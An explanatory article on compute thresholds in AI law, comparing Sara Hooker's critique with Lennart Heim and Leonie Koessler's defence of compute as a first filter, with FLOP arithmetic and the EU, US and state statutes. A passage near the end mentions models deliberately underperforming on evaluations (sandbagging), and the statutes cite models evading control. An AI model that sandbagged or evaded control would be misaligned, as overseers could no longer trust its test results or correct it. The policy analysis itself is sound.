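# Compute thresholds in AI regulation: the dispute between Sara Hooker and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler

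## What a compute threshold is and which laws use one

A compute threshold is an amount of arithmetic set in law. If training an AI model takes more than that amount, the law either places extra duties on the developer or presumes that the model needs closer scrutiny. Legislators use these thresholds to identify the few general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, that might help someone build a weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or that might escape their developers' control. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls such thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". The US government introduced the first one in October 2023. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since put thresholds into statute.

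In July 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the thresholds then in use were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. A month later two policy researchers, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defended training compute as the best first filter available, provided that regulators do not use it alone to decide which safety measures a developer must take. Both sides accept that compute is a rough measure but disagree about how much that matters.

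### Counting operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A total in FLOP measures how much arithmetic a computer has done, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast it works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (2025), a law-journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, including Heim, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. The American order of 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations for models and another of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster with a full speed of 10^20 operations per second, running continuously at that speed, would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

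Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, a computer runs text through the model in small units called tokens (a word or a piece of one), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. For the large first run, which developers call pre-training, a short formula gives a good estimate:

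training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting operations. Each token passes through the model once, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those the formula counts only the parameters in use.)

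Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024 after training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. That was nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 but well under half the American one.

A developer knows both inputs before training starts, which matters to regulators who want precautions in place during training. Heim (2024) lists this among the advantages in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*. Companies used to publish these figures but now often keep them private, so the public numbers for many leading models are estimates. Someone with access to the hardware records can also calculate the compute from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run.

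Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for what to count in the total. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. They leave out trial runs and post-training, which is any later training of the model, such as fine-tuning on specialised examples or reinforcement learning. The legal definitions are broader, so the six-times formula gives a minimum for legal purposes. The EU counts all computation used to enhance a model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. New York and Illinois count the original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. None of these totals includes the computation a finished model uses to answer users. A single answer takes far less computation than a training run, but Pistillo and colleagues note that answering hundreds of millions of users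 can take several orders of magnitude more.

### Why compute looked like a sign of capability

Scaling laws are the reason anyone thought of regulating by arithmetic. They are regularities, found by measuring many training runs, in how a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. In a common form, the error L depends on compute C as

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller runs. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the removable part of the error by the same proportion, which is why the debate runs in powers of ten. The curve holds only if the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. Within that limit, a company could forecast the error of a model it had not yet built. Lower error also tended to come with better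 scores on professional exams and on benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Developers acted on the pattern: by the figures Pistillo and colleagues cite, the compute behind leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. A legislator looking for a number that was available in advance and rose with a model's abilities had an obvious candidate.

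The inference has a weak step, because scaling laws predict error on text, while regulators care about what a model can do. Pistillo and colleagues concede that real-world abilities rise with compute but not smoothly. Smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. Even so, nobody could predict from the smooth error curve where the jump would come, and no scaling law describes how capability leads to risk. Heim himself called the link from compute to capability and risk "perhaps the most controversial" feature of thresholds.

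### The laws

| Instrument | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Above 10^26 operations; above 10^23 for models using mainly biological sequence data | Notify the government of training plans; share safety test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | Above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force; duties apply since August 2025 |
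| California SB 53 (2025) | Above 10^26 operations | Basic transparency report; published safety framework only above $500 million revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | Basic transparency report and incident reports; safety framework only above $500 million revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Above 10^26 operations | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit above $500 million revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
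| Great American AI Act (draft) | Above 10^26 operations | Reporting and third-party audits | Discussion draft of June 2026; not law |

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government any current or planned work on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. When Heim wrote in April 2024, no publicly known model had reached that threshold, although one appeared to have passed the order's lower threshold for models trained on biological data. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but state legislators kept the 10^26 threshold.

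The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has a different legal effect. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk. Its developer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced models.

In the United States, the surviving thresholds are all in state laws, which combine the compute figure with a revenue test. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, a developer that passes the compute threshold and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, along with a transparency report for each model it releases. A developer that passes only the compute threshold must provide a high-level transparency report. The bill does not prescribe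 a particular safety standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, also lists a duty to report certain safety incidents.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes only limited duties on the basis of compute alone. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations. Every developer of one must publish a report when it releases the model, giving a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Developers with $500 million in revenue have heavier obligations, including a safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and regular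 reports, by default every three months, on risks from internal use of their own models. Only these large developers face the act's civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York's governor signed the original version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Michelle Lopes Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reports that legislators dropped two provisions in favour of California's wording. The first limited the Act to models whose computing also cost at least $100 million. The second extended it to distilled models, which are smaller models that a developer trains on the outputs of a larger one. Dropping the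 second provision matters more for this dispute, because distillation is one of the main ways to make a capable model with little training compute.

Illinois followed in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats New York's compute and revenue figures. It also repeats New York's definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Illinois adds an annual audit from 2028, in which a large developer must pay an outside party with no financial ties to it to check its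 compliance, and must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the audit as the point where Illinois goes beyond the other two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three statutes as a national standard in practice, since developers release their leading models nationwide.

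Congress has not yet enacted its own compute threshold. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to gather comments before introducing a formal bill (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft uses the same 10^26 figure. Its provisions include reporting duties, compulsory third-party audits and the pre-emption of some state AI laws, according to *US Federal*, a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper. On 23 July, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the same framework, whose requirements vary with the size of the developer, according to their announcement (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

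California's law is the oldest of the three state statutes, and the state still has choices to make in carrying it out. One is which companies the rules should cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment published this November.

### The authors and the order of their papers

Heim wrote first, posting a summary of his own views on 5 April 2024 and releasing it as a preprint in May. He worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an AI policy research organisation, and drew on a year of research and of conversations with governments and think tanks. The article already contained the core of the later defence, that a threshold should trigger further evaluation and should not be the sole basis for deciding which rules apply. He presented it as a condensed overview and expected more authoritative pieces to follow.

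Hooker submitted her essay on 8 July and revised it on 30 July. It criticized the executive order and the AI Act as written. At the time, she headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, a company that trains and sells language models. Cohere drew on her essay for a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, which urged policymakers to consider thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting FLOP. The company had an interest in where governments set the thresholds, and two of the small models that Hooker praises for beating much larger ones, Command R 35B and Aya 23 8B, are Cohere's. However, her evidence on that point comes largely from a public leaderboard, so readers can check it without relying on her employer. Heim had commitments too, since he had co-written earlier work on governing AI through computing power, and his April article included drafting advice for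 the EU.

The version of *Training Compute Thresholds* that answers Hooker is dated 6 August 2024. Koessler, also of the Centre for the Governance of AI, joined Heim as co-author. None of the three state laws existed yet. California's legislature was still debating an earlier bill, SB 1047, which also defined the models it covered by their training compute. The governor vetoed it that September.

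## Hooker's case against fixed compute thresholds

In July 2024 no deployed model met the executive order's threshold, and Hooker expected the EU's to affect only a few. She called both thresholds precautionary policy, because policymakers had aimed them at future models, believing that larger training runs would bring new dangers. She argues that performance depends less and less on training compute, and that the rules were unclear about how to count it. Researchers cannot predict the scale at which a given ability will appear. She thinks the link between compute and performance is far too unstable for a fixed threshold.

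### Small models that outscore large ones

Her main evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, which tested models that anyone could submit. She took each day's best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. In two years, the average of those daily bests rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. More and more models above 13 billion parameters also scored below the best small model.

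The rise is large, but it probably overstates the progress. The best score on a given day tends to climb as more people submit models, even if the typical model gets no better. Hugging Face replaced the tests in June 2024, partly because some models showed signs of having seen the questions in training. The large models that lost to smaller ones are also weaker evidence than they seem. They show that many large models are poor, but a law aimed at the most advanced models depends on whether the best small model had caught up with the best large one, which they don't show.

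Hooker also compares individual models. Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, scored well below Meta's Llama-3 8B of 2024, although it has more than 22 times as many parameters. But the laws count operations, and a small model can use a lot of them if its developer trains it on enough text. Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta about 15 trillion, so the six-times formula gives:

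Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama-3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The gap in compute is about fivefold. BLOOM 176B, another of the large models Hooker cites as outperformed by smaller ones, shows even more clearly that model size is a poor guide to compute. Its developers trained it on only about 350 billion tokens, using roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than Meta used for its 8-billion-parameter model.

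The comparison supports a narrower version of Hooker's point. Llama-3 8B did better with about a fifth of the compute, so ranking models by compute can put them in the wrong order. But both models were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, below both the EU and US thresholds, so the comparison does not show a model below a legal threshold outperforming one above it.

Hooker gives three main reasons why the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model than it used to. First, developers remove duplicates and weak examples from their data, so they need fewer tokens for the same result. Second, they improve models after the main training run with methods that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions or connecting the model to a search tool. Hooker also includes distillation and extra computation at the time of answering in this group. Third, researchers occasionally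 invent a better architecture (the basic design of the network), such as the transformer in 2017. She expects another such change, because current networks learn common patterns early and then use most of their extra size for rare ones. If she is right, any threshold based on today's designs would lose its meaning, but nobody can say when that might happen.

One of her historical examples does not support her case. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. That was mainly an advance in hardware. As she notes elsewhere in the essay, the number of operations stays the same whatever chip performs them, so better chips do not by themselves weaken a threshold in FLOP.

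She returned to the theme in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, after leaving Cohere's research arm. Dubach (2026) reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that the essay reuses her earlier pairs of models and leaderboard plot. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so reusing them adds little new evidence. The argument is still influential, though. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls falling compute requirements the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of regulation.

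### What counts as an operation

Even if compute tracked performance perfectly, a regulator would need to count it consistently. Hooker cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people have a reason to aim at it. She lists ways a vague definition of FLOP would let developers choose a total that suits them.

Her most striking example is the mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. She asks whether the law should count every expert or only the active ones. The choice could make a large difference for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released after her essay. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on any one token, according to the cloud company General Compute, and DeepSeek trained it on about 14.8 trillion tokens.

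Active parameters: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

All parameters: 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The lower figure is a third of the EU threshold, and the higher one is six times the threshold. The lower figure fits the AI Act better, because the Act counts computation and an expert performs no operations on tokens that never reach it. The lower figure already includes the work each expert does on the tokens that do reach it over the whole run. The higher figure also includes operations that were never performed. Hooker recommends including "all FLOP", and if that means all operations performed, the lower figure is consistent with her recommendation.

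Guidance from two bodies answers many of her other questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published an *Issue Brief* that Cohere's primer cited in July 2024. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, give a third set of answers in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Their answers do not represent the Commission's position.

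Erben and colleagues say developers should count only the active parameters of mixture-of-experts models. The European Commission has no explicit rule on this. It offers the six-times formula for "some dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For other models, a developer can multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, or calculate compute from its hardware records, using the share of the chips' top speed that the run achieved. Both methods point to the lower figure for DeepSeek-V3. The hardware method also resolves Hooker's question about whether to use a chip's theoretical or real output, since it uses the real one.

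Hooker also worried about low-precision arithmetic. Developers save time by storing numbers with fewer digits, and she argued that such operations contribute less to performance, so counting them equally would misjudge the model. The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both chose to count them equally. This seems to matter little for ordinary formats, since Erben and colleagues report that halving the precision from 32 bits to 16 makes only a marginal difference at the same number of operations. It may matter more for networks that use one-bit numbers, where they suggest that the six in the formula could fall as low as 0.16, although they derive that figure from energy savings, not from a count of operations. Hooker also pointed out that the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, which might exempt integer arithmetic. The Commission's rule covers "all operations" but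 does not name integers.

The rules differ more sharply when a developer builds one model out of several. Suppose a developer takes ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, and joins them as the experts of a new one. The European Commission counts the compute behind all the combined weights, which gives at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because joining models does not add up their abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way. In an ensemble, the models stay separate and only their answers are combined. The Frontier Model Forum counts each of those models separately, and the Commission's annex on counting does not mention ensembles.

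Hooker also warned that total compute becomes hard to tally when several developers train the same model in turn. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a later developer normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. Four developers could therefore each add 30% of the original compute, together more than doubling the total, without any of them crossing the one-third mark. The Commission treats the fraction as indicative and can look at individual cases.

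Its guidelines also allow an error of 30% in the reported estimate, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used slightly more than 10^25. That matters for a model close to the threshold, but the error is small compared with the apparent eighteenfold spread for DeepSeek-V3. More seriously, the Commission deliberately excludes the compute used for the larger model in distillation and for reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists both among the methods that improve capabilities but often go uncounted.

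Some of the objections in this part of the essay would remain even if compute were counted better. Hooker observes that a model covering many languages needs more compute to do equally well in each, so a single threshold puts a heavier burden on developers who serve more of the world, including her own employer at the time. The executive order set a lower threshold for biological models, which need much less compute, but a developer could avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Many products also chain several models together or give them tools, which can make the product more capable than any single model whose compute a regulator might count.

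### From prediction error to dangerous abilities

A threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 would be easy to defend if researchers could show that some danger begins there, but Hooker argues that they cannot do this with scaling laws. Scaling laws have been reliable only for estimating a model's error at predicting text, and even those results have sometimes failed to replicate under slightly different assumptions. Each data point requires training a whole model, so researchers often fit their curves to fewer than a hundred points. Policymakers then need to extrapolate the curves across several orders of magnitude, which magnifies small errors in the fit.

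A small, steady gain in a model's reliability can greatly raise its chance of completing a long task. Suppose a cyberattack takes 30 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes the attack with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%. At 98% per step, the probability is 0.98^30, or about 55%. Some of the sudden jumps in test scores may come from all-or-nothing scoring, as critics say, but many real attacks are all-or-nothing too. To place a threshold just below the jump, a regulator would need to know how reliability rises with compute and how many steps the attack takes, and a curve of prediction error shows neither.

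Compute predicts some abilities better than others. Hooker herself cites work in which coding performance followed a fairly predictable curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Erben and colleagues find that compute weakly predicts average performance over many tasks and is unreliable for single tasks. They cite an experiment in which researchers raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 45% to 68%. The fine-tuning used only about 2% of the original training compute, so it hardly changed the model's total FLOP. The experiment shows that a narrow skill can be improved with little compute, but smaller models still seem to lack the broader reasoning of large ones.

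Hooker concludes that no government has justified its number. That is fair if a justification means evidence that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26. The European Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy, but it gave a different reason for its threshold, quoted in Cohere's primer: the capabilities of models above it are "not yet well enough understood". That is a reason to examine those models even without knowing what the examination will find. Hooker's argument is therefore stronger against a law that treats the number as a measure of danger than against one that uses it to choose which models to examine first, which is how Heim and Koessler defend it.

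Hooker could check the executive order's biological threshold against one early case. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the threshold about sixfold, but she saw no sign that it was decidedly riskier than its predecessors. She inferred that the threshold might be too low. An occasional false alarm is a modest burden, though, when a rule only triggers reporting.

Compute also doesn't reflect what a developer does to make a model safer. Two models trained with the same amount of compute fall on the same side of a threshold, even if one had extensive training to refuse harmful requests and the other had none. This is a sound objection to using compute as the final measure of risk. It is a weaker objection to using compute to select which models to examine, since the regulator would have to examine both models to learn which one is safer.

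### A threshold that moves with the field

Hooker contrasts compute with quantities for which governments have successfully used fixed limits, such as birth weight, blood sugar and blood alcohol. Many natural measurements follow a bell curve that changes little over time, but training compute is heavily skewed, with a few runs far above the rest, and its distribution keeps shifting.

The shape of the distribution matters less than Hooker suggests. A drink-driving limit works because a given level of alcohol impairs a driver about as much this year as last, and it would work just as well if drinking habits were badly skewed. The main problem with a fixed compute threshold is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, which is her earlier argument about efficiency.

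Hooker proposes that regulators focus on the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures. If governments fear biological weapons, for example, the index should include tests of biological knowledge. It could also include a measure of general performance, and regulators could compare specialised models only with others of their kind. Cohere's primer gives a simpler version based on regularly updated benchmarks. She points to existing thresholds that change with economic data. The US government raises the limit for certain consumer-credit exemptions with inflation, and the EU sets its poverty line at 60% of median income.

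A percentile threshold is appealing because fixed thresholds are likely to capture more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts, as a median estimate, that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will have passed 10^26, with the number growing faster each year. Regulators may not have the staff to examine them all. A percentile would guarantee that a set share of models is scrutinized, though Hooker says it would guarantee a predictable number. The number depends on which models the regulator includes in the ranking. The totals below are invented to show the size of the effect.

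| Models included in the ranking | Total in the year | Top 5% | Top 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New general-purpose models from large developers | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| All notable new models | 300 | 15 | 30 |
| Every modified version that anyone posts online | 20,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

A regulator using the last of these totals would have far more work than the fixed thresholds are likely to create. Even with an agreed list, one developer's duties would depend on what others release. Under a 10 percent rule, the top four of the 40 models qualify. If small companies release 20 weak models, the total rises to 60 and the top six qualify, so the developers in fifth and sixth place have new duties even though their models haven't changed. If a rival instead releases one stronger model, the model in fourth place drops to fifth out of 41 and no longer qualifies.

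A bigger difficulty is that, before a large run, a developer can plan how much compute it will use but does not know how the finished model will score or what competitors will publish by the end of the year. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main run begins and to notify it within two weeks once they can foresee crossing the threshold. A ranking of finished models would come too late to provide that warning or trigger precautions during training.

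Regulators could fix part of this problem by announcing the cut-off in advance. If last year's top 10 percent began at an index score of 70, this year's threshold could be 70. Competitors' later releases would no longer affect the threshold, but developers would still have to guess their own scores. And if models improved quickly, far more than 10 percent would exceed it. Erben and colleagues suggest a moving threshold based on compute alone, for example one-tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a developer could check its plans against that figure. But this approach drops the index, which Hooker intended to catch small models with dangerous abilities.

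A further weakness of any relative threshold is that a model may fall out of the top 10 percent as better models appear, yet still be able to help with a serious cyberattack. Erben and colleagues note that its risk may shrink anyway as defences improve, but a ranking does not measure those defences.

EU law already combines a fixed threshold with a standard that changes over time. A developer can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by comparing its model with the most advanced ones, whose capabilities the European Commission expects to change. The Commission can also designate a capable model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, or amend the threshold. These provisions address part of Hooker's complaint about rigidity, but they rely on the Commission to notice when the threshold is out of date, whereas she wanted a rule that would update it automatically.

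## Heim and Koessler's case for thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of Hooker's premise. In their account, more training compute lowers a model's prediction error, or loss. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. These relationships are imprecise. An ability can appear suddenly, as GPT-3's arithmetic did, and the harm it does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves. Because the imprecision adds up with each step from compute to risk, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

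Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds anyway, because a regulator needs some way to decide which models to examine and they think every alternative is worse for that purpose. Their case therefore depends mostly on how a regulator can use thresholds in practice.

### What makes compute practical

Heim and Koessler list six features that make training compute suitable as a first filter. It roughly tracks risk. Developers can calculate it easily, and they know it before training begins. They cannot easily reduce it to escape regulation, because doing so would make the model worse. Outsiders could check it without seeing the developer's code or data. It also rises with the cost of the model, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities.

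The point about escaping regulation holds only for a given state of the art, since better algorithms let a developer use less compute. But companies already have strong reasons to economise on compute, so they have little waste to cut. Hiding a large training run by splitting it among cloud companies would also be difficult. In his April article, Heim cites an estimate that a next-generation model needs about ten times the compute of the last one. If the threshold is just above the compute used for current models, a developer training a next-generation model would have to split the run among more than ten providers to keep each share below it.

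Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. Such estimates cover computing for the final run, but not staff or earlier experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) bases the finding in its title on evidence from the share listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A company that crosses the threshold has therefore usually spent much more than the run itself cost, which supports the claim that thresholds spare small developers. Falling prices, however, weaken that claim. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of compute falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year. At that rate, the $7 million run of 2024 would cost about $3.8 million in 2026.

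Outside checking is the feature furthest from current practice. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so in principle they could confirm a developer's compute figure. But in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that regulators still relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them. Billing records could provide a check now, although they miss work on a developer's own chips and don't add up work split among providers. Meters built into the chips could count operations directly, but they would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

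Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator compare two estimates of a model's compute, one based on the model's design and one on the hardware, and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer that used 3 × 10^25 operations but reported 9 × 10^24 would be off by a factor of only about three, and if it altered both estimates, the regulator would see no gap. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's own figures cannot detect fraud. They also propose investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, but an honest developer with better algorithms would attract the same suspicion. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments to obtain cloud records. Compute is probably still easier to verify than capability, which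 a regulator may have to test for itself, but this advantage is mostly unrealised so far.

### What a crude measure may decide

Heim and Koessler's central rule is that a crude metric should trigger only duties that are light and reversible. A developer whose model crosses the threshold might have to notify the government, test the model, assess its risks and tighten security as a precaution, but should be able to relax that security later if the model proves safe enough. A regulator needs better evidence than a count of operations before requiring burdensome steps to reduce risk.

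Suppose 20 models cross a threshold in a year and three turn out to have dangerous abilities. Under this rule, the developers report and test all 20, but only the three dangerous models need expensive safeguards. If compute alone determined which models needed safeguards, the other 17 would need them too. The rule limits the cost of false alarms, but a dangerous model below the threshold still triggers no duties.

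Heim and Koessler allow an exception for thresholds so high that they affect only a handful of rich companies. For example, they would use compute to decide which large cloud providers must check their customers' identities.

Heim and Koessler are also unsure whether the method works in biology. A compute threshold makes sense only where more compute reliably brings more capability, and researchers have published little on scaling laws for biological models. Data quality matters much more for specialised biological tools. These tools also need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them might cover too many developers to supervise. Hooker had similar doubts about the executive order's biological threshold.

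### One model's path through the EU AI Act

If a company plans a general-purpose model that will take 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the presumption in Article 51(2) applies and Article 52(1) requires the company to notify the European Commission. The notice may be due before training is complete, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically be sure of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before the main run. They recommend further notices after training and when the model is final, because little can be said about a model's risks before it exists.

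Article 55 requires the company to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, according to the news site EUbusiness.

The company can contest the classification under Article 52(2). It has the burden of proof and, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, must base its argument on the model's capabilities. If it succeeds, Heim and Koessler expect that it can stop further evaluations and drop its precautionary security measures. But Erben and colleagues point out that a company that gives notice before training has no finished model to test, so it can do little more than compare its design with existing models. It may therefore have to carry out the early duties first and contest the classification later.

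This procedure comes close to what Heim and Koessler want, with compute as the trigger and evidence about the model considered afterwards. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must exhibit both high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. This reading would bring the procedure even closer to their position, because compute would settle only part of the classification.

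The Act also goes further than their rule allows. Article 55 applies its duties on mitigation and cybersecurity to every model with systemic risk, so a count of operations can set off costly obligations before anyone has found a dangerous ability. Heim and Koessler reply that the codes of practice, which spell out how to comply, can and should make the required safeguards depend on test results. Developers have a strong reason to follow a code, since the Act then presumes they comply. The reply is reasonable, but it means the Act fits their rule only if the people who write the codes tie the safeguards to test results.

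The Commission can designate models below the threshold under Article 51(1)(b). *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a language model trained on biological data with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission would have to build a separate case for each such model.

### Compute compared with other measures

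Heim and Koessler rate eleven possible measures in what they call a first-pass ranking. The ratings are their own judgements. Five of the eleven show why they put compute first:

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to circumvent | Known before training | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
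| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Compute ranks first because of its scores on the practical criteria, although it does not score best at tracking risk. The ranking therefore persuades only readers who agree that a first filter should be quick, cheap and available early. Some ratings of the alternatives also look generous. For example, Heim and Koessler rate capability evaluations "medium" for ease of measurement in the table but call them "very challenging" in the text.

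Heim and Koessler think evaluations cannot come first, mainly because the results arrive too late and forecasts of them are unreliable. The scores in Hooker's index would also arrive too late. If thieves might steal the model while it is training, the developer needs strong security before anyone has a test result.

The tests have problems too. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the answers a lot, and failing to find a dangerous ability does not show that the model lacks it. A developer could choose favorable tests or train a model to do badly on the important ones. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the first paper on evaluating dangerous capabilities was only about a year old, so better methods may weaken some of these objections, though they would not remove the problem of timing.

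*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 opinion piece in Transformer, adds an argument about cost. It warns that without a threshold, developers would have to run thousands of expensive evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no danger, and that start-ups would suffer most. This is a good reason not to test every model, but Hooker never proposed doing so. Her index could use cheap public benchmarks to select models for the expensive tests. Heim and Koessler's points about gaming and timing are better replies to her.

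Effective compute adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If a developer uses 10^25 operations to reach a loss that would have taken 4 × 10^25 with older methods, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10^25. But on a mathematics test, the same model might match an older one trained with 10^26 operations, and researchers have not agreed which comparison to use. Publishing the figure could also reveal a company's technical progress to its rivals. Heim and Koessler consider the measure highly promising, but for now they recommend it only for companies' internal safety policies.

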